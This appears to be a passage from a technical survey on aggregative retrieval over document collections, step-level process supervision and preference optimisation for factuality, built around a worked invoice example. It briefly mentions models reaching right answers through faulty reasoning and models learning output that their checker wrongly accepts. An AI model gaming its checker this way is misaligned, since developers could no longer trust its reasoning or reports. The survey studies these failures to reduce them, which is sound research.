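The researchers' own system, DFA, retrieved 21.1% of the evidence. It first clarifies ambiguous questions, then filters the collection with keywords such as "legal" and "law" instead of ranking it. It keeps the passages it filters out, so it can return to them if a filter is too strict. Finally, the model judges the remaining passages in batches and merges duplicates. With the newer Gemini 3 Flash, DFA retrieved 49.0%.

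Ordinary RAG's counts were nevertheless more accurate, off by 2.3 on average compared with 3.2 for DFA with the same model. More than half of the benchmark's questions have an answer of five or less, so guessing a small number often gives a count close to the right one. A tester who scores only the final count can easily mistake such guesses for an ability to count.

*NGDBench* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in retrieval from graph databases. Its retrieval system fetched the 15 facts most similar to the question. On a graph of financial transactions, the system's median error on numerical questions was 161.5 times the true value. When DeepSeek V3.2 or Qwen3-Coder instead translated the question into a database query, the median error was about 10% of the true value.

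Retrieval did much better, and became competitive with the written queries, when the question named a candidate and asked whether it met the conditions. Checking whether O5 is a Q3 order from South takes only one invoice and one customer file, so a short list of passages may be enough.

### Extracting a table first

An alternative is to read every document in advance and copy the facts that matter into a table. Koshorek, Granot and colleagues built a system that does this and then translates each question into a query on the table (*Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions*, 2025). They tested it on 350 synthetic hotel pages, 22 Wikipedia pages about football World Cups, and 50 aggregative questions from FinanceBench, a benchmark of company filings. The scores are the percentage of answers that an automated judge accepted.

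| System | Hotels | World Cup | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG, 40 passages | 33.1 | 67.6 | 59.8 |
| As much text as fits in the prompt | 47.3 | 44.1 | 4.0 |
| OpenAI's system with file search | 18.4 | 56.6 | 59.3 |
| Structured RAG, model-written schema | 51.8 | 76.9 | 23.4 |
| Structured RAG, hand-made schema | 89.9 | 85.6 | 72.5 |

The hotel questions are the best test of retrieval because no model had seen the pages in training. OpenAI's o3 scored 4.9% on them without any documents. On the World Cup questions, it scored 71.2% without documents, higher than its 67.6% with ordinary RAG. For the RAG runs, the researchers had told it to use only the retrieved text, which was incomplete. When asked for the average number of goals per tournament, it averaged only 13 of the 22 tournaments and answered 133.8 instead of 123.64.

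OpenAI's system could search the hotel pages several times, yet it did worse than a single search. Koshorek and colleagues attribute this to the model's inability to determine when it had found everything.

The large gap between the last two rows comes from the first step of extraction, choosing a schema (the list of fields in the table). Structured RAG shows GPT-4o 12 documents and 10 sample questions. Over four rounds, the model drafts and refines a schema with a type, a description and example values for each field. For the invoices, the schema should include the order number, customer, date and amount. If it leaves out the date, no later query can exclude the Q2 order. The researchers wrote a good schema by hand in only a few hours, and it raised the hotel score by 38 points.

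Structured RAG also puts everything in one table with one row per document. The manager's question needs a join between orders and customers, so the system could answer it only if each invoice included the customer's region.

In the second step, a model reads each document and fills in the fields, and a program checks that each value has the right type. This check rejects "unknown" as an amount but accepts 1,020 where the document has 1,200. Chao, Guan and colleagues (2025) found in *Relational Deep Dive* that, for difficult collections, up to 30% of rows contained errors when a model filled in the fields without further checks.

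The third step is to put all values in the same units. In the FinanceBench test, the model-written schema described one field only as "The capital expenditure of the company". The system stored 1 for two companies, although one had spent a million and the other a billion. A schema can prevent some of these mistakes by naming the currency and scale. It is safer still to have the model copy the number and its unit as printed, and let a program convert them.

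Finally, the system must recognise when different names refer to the same customer or company, and connect the right records. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Tables* on 203 synthetic documents averaging 43,000 tokens. They generated the documents from existing databases, so they knew what the tables should contain. They scored each model by F1, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 100.

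| Model | Tables of entities | Tables of links | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.1 | 72.3 | 75.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9 | 63.2 | 73.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.1 | 65.5 | 70.8 |

All three models did worse on links than on entities, even though the researchers gave them the correct entity tables when testing links. A link can depend on facts in different parts of a document. For example, if Alice leads the mobile team and the mobile team manages Project X, the table should connect Alice to Project X. The scoring accepts text that is at least 90% similar to the correct value, although a join on a customer's name usually needs an exact match.

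### Extraction errors that survive exact arithmetic

A database adds up whatever is in its tables. If one extraction error gets into the company's tables, a correctly written query gives these answers:

| Error in the tables | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | South, 2,250 of 6,200 | 36.3% |
| O5 linked to a customer who is not in the customer table | North, 2,150 of 5,750 | 37.4% |
| O3 stored as 1.8 because the invoice was in thousands | North, 2,150 of 4,401.8 | 48.8% |
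| Customer C1 entered twice | North, 3,350 of 7,400 | 45.3% |
| O6 dated to Q3 | North, 4,150 of 8,200 | 50.6% |
| O7 missing | South, 2,250 of 5,100 | 44.1% |

The database reports none of these errors unless somebody has set up rules to catch them. An ordinary join drops an order whose customer it cannot find, so a bad link to O5 has the same effect as failing to retrieve the order. If C1 is duplicated, the join matches O1 with both copies and counts the order twice. Rules requiring unique customer numbers and a known customer for every order would catch both errors, but not the wrong unit, the wrong date or the missing invoice. The missing O7 is especially easy to overlook because the answer still names the right region.

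To measure this effect separately from errors in writing queries, Li and colleagues took three clean graphs, added realistic faults such as missing links and corrupted values, and ran the correct queries on the damaged versions. Any lost points were therefore ones that better query writing could not have recovered. On questions that ask for a list, the correct queries scored an F1 of 0.91 on the social network graph, 0.79 on the biomedical graph and 0.47 on the financial graph.

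Chao and colleagues try to catch extraction errors before anyone queries the table. They train small classifiers on the internal activations of the model that fills the table, and use them to predict which cells are wrong. A person or a stronger model then checks the flagged cells. The researchers report that this reduced error rates from as much as 30% to below 1%. The method requires access to the model's activations, which commercial services generally don't provide.

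The paper also guarantees that the method flags a wrong cell with probability at least 1 − α, where the user chooses α. Some errors will get through even if this guarantee holds. It assumes that the labelled examples used to set the method's threshold are exchangeable with the new documents, meaning roughly that both come from the same pool in random order. A supplier that changes its invoice layout could break this assumption. The paper is also inconsistent about which examples set the threshold. The proof uses only wrong cells, while the stated procedure uses all cells. The difference matters because, if 5% of cells are wrong, a method can be right about 95% of all cells and still miss every wrong one.

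### Building sets for each question

Extracting a table in advance works only for questions about the chosen fields. In *Scalable RAG*, Hasson, Chakravarty and colleagues (2026) instead build the structure when a question arrives. In their system, ScalableRAG, a model writes a text pattern, and a program applies it to every document in a named set. The program saves the matches and the non-matches as two new sets, which the model can filter again, combine or count. The model can also write a pattern that extracts a value from each document, and the program can add up or average the values.

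For the manager's question, the model might first select invoices whose dates contain the word "July", "August" or "September", which would miss an invoice dated "14/08". To help the model notice such mistakes, the program reports how many excluded documents still contain an important word from the question and shows excerpts from both the selected and the excluded documents. The model can then revise its pattern.

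Hasson and colleagues call the result "execution exactness" because each set contains every document that fits the pattern and each calculation uses the whole set. Whether the pattern captures what the manager meant still depends on the model, and the researchers acknowledge that their diagnostics cannot certify that it does.

ScalableRAG scored 71.7 on 138 questions about 50 hotel pages, compared with 35.5 for Structured RAG and 31.5 for A-RAG, which searches repeatedly but doesn't save sets. All three used GPT-4.1. ScalableRAG's score fell to 38.4 when it kept the pattern search but not the saved sets, so most of its advantage came from reusing complete intermediate results.

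The advantage was smaller on the full collection of 350 hotels. ScalableRAG scored 56.0, or 62.4 with a light index, compared with 46.6 for Structured RAG with a model-written schema. Hasson and colleagues did not test Structured RAG with a hand-made schema, because their other systems received no such help. That version had scored 89.9 in its developers' own test. The two tests used different models and judges, but the gap is so large that a company should probably write the schema itself if it knows its questions in advance.

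ScalableRAG also answered questions over five million documents in about 15 seconds each, with a score of 81.5. Each answer in that benchmark depends on a few linked facts, so the result shows that the system can find facts quickly in a very large collection but gives little evidence about whether it can count everything in one. Hasson and colleagues expect the system to be weaker when one document describes many separate items or when a question needs joins in which many records match many others.

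### When a count is complete

Before a company can call a count complete, it needs an independent list of the documents that should exist. If invoices are numbered O1 to O7 and O5 is absent, the company can tell that an invoice is missing. If nobody scanned O5, no method of reading the other six invoices can find it.

The system must then judge every document on the list. It should record each one as a match, a non-match or unresolved, and the three totals should add up to the number of documents listed. While any document is unresolved, the system should report the count as provisional. ScalableRAG has a similar safeguard for when a search of a large collection returns too many results to save as a set. It shows the model a preview marked as inexact and does not let the model count the results in it.

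Even when every document has been covered, some of the decisions may be wrong. A person should inspect some of the rejected documents and compare the total with an independent figure. If bank receipts for the Q3 orders come to 6,200, a total of 5,750 is too low. This comparison can miss errors that cancel out or that put a sale in the wrong region.

A system that counts or totals facts across documents cannot leave out the documents it is unsure about. If a company did this with its invoices, it would get the wrong total. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) could leave documents out of *CorpusQA* because they were building a benchmark. They had three models extract each value several times and kept a document only if there was a clear majority for every field. This worked well for their purpose. People who checked 2,000 of the extracted records disagreed with the models on up to 6% of them, depending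 on the collection, and a second review agreed with the models every time.

### When to read every document

Lu and colleagues used their benchmark to compare ways of answering aggregative questions as a collection grows. One such question is how many companies received more cash from financing than from their operations. The table shows the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, when it received the whole collection in one prompt, read it in pieces while keeping notes, or used RAG.

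| Collection size | Whole collection | In pieces, with notes | RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 tokens | 80.2% | 67.6% | 55.9% |
| 1 million | 50.7% | 45.0% | 17.4% |
| 4 million | too long | 22.1% | 2.4% |
| 10 million | too long | 11.1% | 1.2% |

Reading everything was better than RAG at every size but far from exact. GPT-5 scored only slightly better on the smallest collections, at 82.0%. Newer models may do better on long prompts. In many of the tests with 4 or 10 million tokens, RAG retrieved fewer passages than there were documents, so it could not have gathered all the evidence.

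These results are a reason to separate reading from arithmetic. A model can read one invoice at a time and copy out a few fields, while ordinary software stores the records and adds up the amounts. The model then doesn't have to process hundreds of figures at once, and a person can check each record against a single document.

The compute needed depends on the length of the documents and how often people ask about them. The 350 hotel pages contain about 209,000 tokens, so a model can read them all with little compute. The 360 filings in FinanceBench contain about 39 million, so reading them for every question would be wasteful. Extracting the same fields once lets a model answer later questions with little compute, and new filings can be added as they arrive. For a single question about a large collection, pattern searches like ScalableRAG's may be better if the documents use consistent wording.

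If the manager only wants a rough idea of which regions are growing, a sample of invoices may be enough, provided the answer is labelled as an estimate. For a total that goes into the accounts, the company has to process every invoice. There are only seven, so there is no reason to rank them beforehand.

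## Checking and rewarding each reasoning step

A model that has read all seven invoices still has to pick out the Q3 orders, match them with regions, add up the amounts and compare the sums. Suppose it skips most of this and concludes that South won because O3, the largest order of the quarter, came from a South customer. South is correct, so a grader who looks only at the final answer will accept it. The shortcut would fail in any quarter in which another region won with several smaller orders.

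Outcome supervision means training or selecting by the final answer alone. Process supervision, also called step-level supervision, uses a judgment of each reasoning step, so a developer can reject the shortcut even when it happens to give the right region.

### How a process reward model works

A process reward model is a language model trained to estimate whether each step of a solution is correct. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI built one for competition mathematics. They first trained a version of GPT-4 to write solutions with one step per line. People then labelled the steps positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first mistake. The team trained another version of GPT-4 to predict each step's label after the step's last token. The training set had about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

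Labelling is slow, so the team mostly showed people solutions that the current reward model rated highly but whose final answer was wrong. The reward model must have been wrong about at least one step in each. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

The simplest use of a process reward model is to choose among several solutions. A generator writes N solutions to the same problem, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Lightman and colleagues score a solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps are correct. A solution with step probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.60 scores 0.58, while one with four steps at 0.95 scores 0.81, so the system returns the second. Multiplication puts long solutions at a slight disadvantage, but scoring by the weakest step gave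 almost the same accuracy. This approach requires much more computation than writing one solution, and it can't help if all N solutions are wrong.

Developers can also use step judgments in reinforcement learning, which changes the model that writes the solutions. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of answers to one question and gives answer i the advantage

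A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where r_i is the answer's reward. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model answers the manager's question four times, twice with South and twice with North. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

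Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If one of the South answers used the shortcut about O3, training reinforces the shortcut as strongly as careful addition. If one of the North answers matched every order with the right region and then left O5 out of the sum, training also discourages the correct matching. Step judgments let the developer treat these parts differently.

### Results in mathematics in 2022 and 2023

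Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, made the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision. They used a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. For process supervision, they trained the model to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. For outcome supervision, they showed it five worked examples, sampled solutions from it and trained it on those that reached the right answer. Each system wrote 96 solutions per problem and chose one, either by majority vote or with a reward model. People checked the reasoning behind 200 correct answers from each system.

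| Training | Selection | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Process | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The first two rows show nearly the same rate of wrong answers, but the outcome-trained model reached its correct answers through faulty reasoning much more often. In one solution about face masks, it wrote that there are "2 days in a day" and still got the correct total of 12. The rates of faulty reasoning are rough because the graders often disagreed. The outcome-trained model's rate was 7.9% if both graders had to object to a step and 31.7% if one objection was enough.

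More surprisingly, the last two rows show that a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right did almost as well as one trained on step labels. The outcome-trained model's predictions agreed with people's judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They caution that the result may be specific to mathematics, where a faulty step seldom leads to the right number.

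A reward model can also help a system decide when to abstain. When Uesato and colleagues let the process-trained system decline the 30% of problems on which its chosen solution scored lowest, its error rate on the problems it answered fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

Lightman and colleagues found a clearer advantage for process supervision on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Given 1,860 solutions per problem, their process reward model picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent exams, with 100 solutions each, it picked a correct one for 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

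Those two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the team ran a smaller test that used the same solutions and varied only the labels. Process supervision did better at every training set size. Lightman and colleagues think Uesato and colleagues saw so little difference in final answers because of how much labelling they did. Uesato and colleagues had fewer than 10,000 step labels, and a few step labels are about as useful as many outcome labels.

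### Cheaper labels and stronger outcome training

Researchers have since looked for ways to avoid paying people to label steps. Li, Luo and Du (2024), in *FG-PRM*, start from correct solutions and have a language model insert errors. The model identifies steps that could plausibly contain a given type of error, then writes faulty versions of them. The errors are of six types: contradicting the problem, contradicting an earlier step, ignoring an instruction, miscalculating, contradicting a known fact, and making up something nobody can verify. The researchers train a separate checker for each type and add up the logarithms of the checkers' scores.

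When choosing among 64 solutions to a MATH problem, the six checkers together picked a correct one 57% of the time, compared with 53% for a reward model trained on human labels and 48% for majority voting. The synthetic training set was many times larger than the human-labelled one, which may explain part of the gain.

The larger change since 2023 has been the success of reinforcement learning on final answers. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) lists DeepSeek-R1, which was trained this way, at 97.3% on the same 500 MATH problems with one attempt at each. Lightman and colleagues had needed 1,860 attempts per problem and a reward model to reach 78.2%. R1's result shows that developers no longer need step labels to get high accuracy on problems whose answers a program can check. However, R1 also started from a stronger base model, so the difference between the two scores does not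 measure the effect of the training method. The benchmark also grades only final answers, so it does not measure how often R1 reaches a correct answer through faulty reasoning.

### Checking factual reasoning against evidence

A checker can judge many mathematical steps from the problem and the earlier steps. It also needs the invoice and the customer file to judge a step such as "order O5 came from a customer in South".

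Li and Ng's method, factuality-aware step-wise policy optimisation (FSPO), supplies this evidence during training. A checker called HHEM-2.1 compares each sentence of the model's reasoning with the evidence. The sentence scores 1 if it follows from the evidence, −1 if it contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. "O5 was worth 450" would score 1, "Now for the regions" 0, and "O5 came from North" −1. For an answer with N sentences, the total reward is

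R = R_answer + (1/N) · (sum of the sentence scores)

where R_answer is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. After computing GRPO's advantages from these rewards, FSPO reverses the sign for any sentence whose score disagrees with the advantage of the whole answer. Training therefore encourages a supported sentence in a poor answer and discourages a false one in a good answer.

Li and Ng trained models on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, rose from 38.2% to 58.4%. On HaluEval, where the model chooses the factually correct one of two answers, accuracy rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. The model's GSM8K score rose from 65.2% to 89.5%. These gains are measured against the model before this training, so ordinary reinforcement learning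 could account for some of them. Li and Ng also report that FSPO outperformed plain GRPO on HaluEval and on mathematics throughout training, but they show this only in a chart.

Under FSPO, a wrong answer that follows a series of supported sentences earns a reward of 0 + 1 = 1, the same as a correct answer that follows only neutral sentences. A model can therefore earn reward by copying facts from the invoices, even if they don't help answer the question.

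*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) combines a similar fact score with a reward for declining to answer. It splits the reasoning into individual facts and rewards the share that a reference text supports. A correct answer adds 2 points, declining adds 1, and a wrong answer subtracts 1. The output's format adds or subtracts another point. In a test on 300 SimpleQA questions, wrong answers from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell from 78.0% to 57.7%. The drop came from more abstentions, which rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. The model answered five questions correctly both before and after training.

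The fact score contributed little to this result. With a reward for format alone, the model answered 74.0% of the questions wrongly. Adding only the fact score raised this to 80.7%, while adding only the answer reward lowered it to 60.7%. Adding both lowered it to 57.7%, just nine fewer wrong answers than with the answer reward alone. On a Chinese version of the test, the error rate was 41.0% without the fact score and 58.3% with it. Most of the reduction in hallucination seems to have come from rewarding whole answers, including abstentions, which is a separate method from checking each step.

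### FaithRL and the evidence a question requires

A step can be true without helping to answer the question. For example, "Order O6 was worth 2,000" agrees with the invoices, but O6 is from Q2 and doesn't belong in a Q3 total. FSPO would still give this step full marks. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, February 2026) instead compares each step with the smallest set of facts needed to answer the question, and counts the step as unfaithful if it uses anything else.

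Their method has two parts. The first is a reward for the whole answer, based on how the model performed before training. Let x0 be its rate of correct answers and y0 its rate of hallucinated ones. The reward is

- +y0 if the answer is correct
- 0 if the model abstains from a question that it could have answered from the documents
- −x0 if it hallucinates.

If the documents do not contain the answer, abstaining counts as correct and earns y0.

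On questions that the documents do answer, this works like the test scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, with a penalty of x0/y0 points for each wrong answer. Answering raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right exceeds x0/(x0 + y0). On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining two to four facts, Llama-3.1-8B began with 54.1% correct (x0) and 32.8% hallucinated (y0), so its threshold is about 62%. Qwen2.5-7B began with 59.2% and 16.3%, so its threshold is about 78%. A model that already hallucinates little therefore needs to be more confident before answering improves its expected score.

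The second part changes how strongly training affects each step. The usual GRPO update for every token in a step is multiplied by a weight M:

| | Step uses only required evidence | Step uses anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Answer's advantage is positive | M = 1 | M = α |
| Answer's advantage is zero or negative | M = α | M = 1 |

The number α lies between 0 and 1, and the team got its best results with α = 0. At that setting, the O3 shortcut earns no credit for reaching the right region, and a correct match between order and region is not penalised when the final sum is wrong. Unsupported steps get the full penalty in answers with below-average rewards and are ignored in better answers. FSPO is stricter because it penalises a sentence that contradicts the evidence even in a good answer.

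Gui and colleagues trained both models on MuSiQue and tested them on three sets of multi-step questions. For some of the questions, they removed a document needed to answer, so that "I don't know" became the right answer. Their comparison includes TruthRL, which gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a hallucination. The table shows averages over the three sets.

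| Method | Llama: correct | Llama: hallucinated | Qwen: correct | Qwen: hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 62.3% | 30.4% | 67.8% | 16.2% |
| GRPO, final answer only | 80.7% | 16.1% | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| TruthRL | 81.2% | 13.1% | 82.2% | 9.3% |
| FSPO | 73.0% | 11.8% | 66.0% | 18.3% |
| KnowRL | 78.7% | 17.7% | 75.8% | 20.1% |
| FaithRL | 84.3% | 9.8% | 82.4% | 7.3% |

Compared with GRPO and TruthRL, FaithRL lowered the hallucination rate by 4.7 percentage points and raised correctness by 1.6 points, averaged over both models. The gain in correctness comes entirely from Llama. Qwen with FaithRL was slightly less accurate than with plain GRPO, though it hallucinated half as often.

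The team also tested the two parts separately on Qwen. Replacing GRPO's reward with the new one lowered hallucination from 14.4% to 8.8%, and adding the step weights lowered it further to 7.3%. So the reward for the whole answer accounted for most of the drop, as in KnowRL. The step weights mainly restored correctness, which the new reward alone had reduced from 82.8% to 79.8%. Using the weights without the new reward gave a worse result, with 77.8% correct and 12.0% hallucinated.

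The step weights presumably also improved the reasoning itself. During training, the share of Qwen's steps that passed the check, meaning they used only required evidence, rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, whereas GRPO and TruthRL produced no meaningful improvement. Checking the steps added 13.7% to the computing time.

FaithRL also requires a list of the necessary facts for every training question. MuSiQue comes with such lists, and they are short. For the manager's question, the list would have to contain all six Q3 orders and their customers' regions, and compiling it reliably is the hardest part of finding the total.

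### Does rewarding only the answer increase hallucination?

Li and Ng argue that reinforcement learning on final answers makes models hallucinate more. Their best evidence is a comparison of DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a related model without large-scale training of this kind. Higher scores are better:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 53.0 | 45.2 | 59.0 | 62.4 |
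| HaluEval | 70.6 | 51.8 | 62.6 | 70.2 |
| HalluQA, a Chinese test | 59.1 | 51.1 | 53.1 | 56.0 |

R1 did worse than V3 on all three tests. Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, and traced most of R1's errors to incorrect reasoning steps. But in the same table, OpenAI's o1, which also learned to reason through reinforcement learning, did better than GPT-4o on all three tests.

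Li and Ng's other comparisons are weaker. They include several small models that learned by imitating R1's written reasoning, with no reinforcement learning of their own. One scored only 11.6% on HaluEval, where guessing between the two answers should give about 50%. A score that far below chance suggests something besides hallucination contributed, perhaps answers in the wrong format.

They also offer a theoretical explanation. If a model has a small probability p of answering correctly, most of its attempts receive no reward, and training depends on rare successes. The standard deviation of the training signal is then about √((1 − p)/p) times its mean, or roughly 10 times for p = 0.01. A model that always gives the same wrong answer gets no signal to move it away from that answer. These arguments explain why a model may fail to improve or may remain confidently wrong, but they do not show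 that it will hallucinate more than it did before training.

The results from Gui and colleagues suggest the opposite. GRPO with a reward for the final answer alone cut Llama's hallucination rate from 30.4% to 16.1%, and Qwen's from 16.2% to 14.4%. The two methods with factual step rewards, FSPO and KnowRL, raised Qwen's rate. Gui and colleagues ran these rival methods themselves, and the original developers might have tuned them better.

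Differences in the training questions may explain much of the disagreement. Gui and colleagues had models answer from supplied documents, and the correct answer to some questions was "I don't know." When the training set includes such questions, rewarding only correct answers still teaches a model to abstain sometimes. If every training question has an answer, the same reward only encourages guessing.

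A study's results also depend on whether it looks for hallucinations in the answer or in the reasoning. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters on questions about supplied texts. On news articles, 67.4% of the model's answers agreed with the text, but only 6% of its chains of reasoning were free of unsupported sentences. That share rose to 39.1% when the researchers looked only at the steps most relevant to the answer.

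Nie and colleagues report that GRPO training on outcomes made hallucinations in the reasoning worse, even though the share of answers that agreed with the text rose from 66.2% to 77.3% across five datasets. The answers also became less accurate, as their average overlap with the reference answers fell from 44.9% to 38.7%.

Nie and colleagues also call their method FaithRL, but it differs from Gui and colleagues' method. When a checker flags a sentence, the system cuts the reasoning off just before that sentence and has the model continue from there. Training can then compare two continuations of the same reasoning. The method raised the share of faithful answers to 79.8%, only 2.5 points above GRPO, but raised overlap with the reference answers to 62.3%.

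Rewarding only outcomes can therefore leave faulty reasoning uncorrected or make it worse, as Uesato and colleagues had already found in mathematics. The evidence does not show that this practice generally makes answers less truthful.

### Why checked steps do not guarantee the answer

Even an imperfect checker can greatly reduce errors in a long chain of reasoning. Suppose a model takes ten steps, each with an independent 2% chance of error. The probability that all ten are correct is 0.98^10, or 81.7%. If a checker finds and repairs 90% of the errors, the chance of error per step falls to 0.2%, and the probability that all ten are correct rises to 0.998^10, or 98.0%.

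This calculation assumes that the checker never makes a correct step wrong. If it did so for 0.5% of correct steps, the chance of error per step would be about 0.69%, and only 93.3% of chains would be error-free. The errors it misses may also not be random. A second checker that independently repaired 90% of the remaining errors would raise the share of error-free chains from the original 98.0% to 99.8%. But if the second checker had learned from similar data and missed the same errors as the first, the share would stay at 98.0%.

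Real checkers may well do worse than this example. To test their checker, FG-PRM, Li and colleagues had people label mistakes in ChatGPT's solutions. On steps that contradicted the problem, FG-PRM had an F1 score of 0.526 out of 1, compared with 0.394 for an ordinary process reward model. Both checkers therefore missed many errors, raised many false alarms, or both.

Lightman and colleagues give examples of errors that their much larger reward model accepted. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball back, and the problem asks for the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The correct answer is 1/3, because two of the six balls Bob chooses from are the colour Alice moved. The accepted solution counted only one of them and gave 1/6.

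Choosing among many solutions can make such mistakes more likely to get through, because the system picks the solution that the checker scores highest. On the easiest MATH problems, the outcome reward model's accuracy fell slightly as the number of solutions grew, though the process reward model's did not. A similar problem can arise in reinforcement learning if a model learns to produce output that its checker wrongly accepts. Nie and colleagues add a penalty to their reward to limit this.

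The theory behind FaithRL does not provide a guarantee either. Gui and colleagues assume that a chain of reasoning that uses all the required evidence gives the correct answer, and that one that uses only required evidence never gives a hallucinated answer. They acknowledge that these assumptions are idealised and report that they hold in over 80% of cases, a figure that averages results from before and after training. The first assumption held in 72.9% of the relevant cases before training and 91.2% afterwards. The second held in 89.5% before training and 96.1% afterwards, when 399 of the 10,208 chains that used only required evidence still ended in a hallucinated answer. The team also relied on another language model to decide which chains met the conditions.

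A model's written steps may not show how it reached its answer. Uesato and colleagues note that most of the computation takes place in the model's internal activations, so a sound written argument can accompany an answer the model reached in some other way.

For the company's sales, the hardest error to catch would again be an omission. If the model adds up the other five Q3 orders correctly but never mentions O5, every step it writes will pass the check. A checker would have to select the Q3 orders itself to notice the gap, and if it is a language model, it can miss O5 too. A database query does not skip orders this way, and a proof checker can verify steps once someone has written them in a formal language.

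## Training a model to prefer factual answers or to abstain

A developer who has no labels for individual steps can still compare whole answers. Suppose a model answers the manager's question twice, once with "South, with 2,250 of 6,200" and once with "North, with 2,150 of 5,750", which leaves out order O5. Preference optimisation makes the first answer more likely relative to the second. Because the method needs only pairs of answers and a judgment of which is better, it also works for factual questions, where there may be no steps to check.

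### How direct preference optimisation works

The most common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. The older method first trains a reward model on people's choices between answers, then trains the language model to earn high rewards, while DPO combines these two steps into one.

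The derivation starts from a standard model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model. If answer y to question x has reward r(x, y), the probability that a judge prefers answer w to answer l is

P(w preferred to l) = σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

The developer wants high rewards but does not want the model to drift far from the reference model, a frozen copy from before this training. So the objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference. *Users as Annotators* (2025) gives the formula for the model that does best on this objective:

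P*(y|x) = P_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(P*(y|x) / P_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

When we put this into the Bradley–Terry formula, the term with Z(x) cancels because it is the same for both answers. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the judge's choice:

loss = −log σ(β · m), where m = log(P(w|x) / P_ref(w|x)) − log(P(l|x) / P_ref(l|x))

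The margin m measures how much training has raised the odds of w against l. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, DPO still learns a reward model, but the language model's own probabilities define the reward.

Here is the loss for the pair above, with β = 0.1 and made-up probabilities for the two answers:

| Stage | South (preferred) | North (rejected) | m | Loss |
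|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 6% | 0 | 0.693 |
| South rises, North falls | 4% | 3% | 1.386 | 0.626 |
| Both fall | 1% | 0.75% | 1.386 | 0.626 |

The last two rows have the same loss, although in the last one the correct answer is half as likely as it was at the start. DPO rewards only the change in the odds between the two answers. If both answers become less likely, the lost probability goes to other answers, which may also be wrong.

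In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) warn that DPO tends to do this when the correct answer starts out very unlikely. In their tests on base models (which have had only pretraining), DPO alone lowered accuracy on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, from 13.1% to 9.7% for Qwen3-4B and from 23.7% to 15.7% for Llama3-8B. But on another set, drawn from Wikidata, it raised Llama's accuracy from 27.6% to 54.4%. Adding a second loss that directly trains the model to write the correct answer raised PopQA accuracy to 37.7% for Qwen and 50.2% for Llama.

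### Building pairs where the better answer is the factual one

DPO makes a model more factual only if the preferred answers are more factual. People often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a correct one. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of somebody who asks for the capital of Australia and prefers an elaborate sentence about Sydney to the single word "Canberra", so DPO on that pair teaches the model to say Sydney.

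Two methods from 2024, FactTune and FLAME, used factuality scores to choose which answers a model should prefer. Chaduvula and colleagues describe FactTune as ranking answers by these scores, and FLAME as training in several stages with separate rewards for factuality and for following instructions.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, built pairs in a similar way to compare with their own method. A model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the researchers split each answer into claims and checked them against web pages. They then paired the two answers with the largest gap in the share of correct claims, provided their lengths differed by less than 10%. Without this limit, a model could learn to prefer short or long answers instead of accurate ones.

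### F-DPO on seven models

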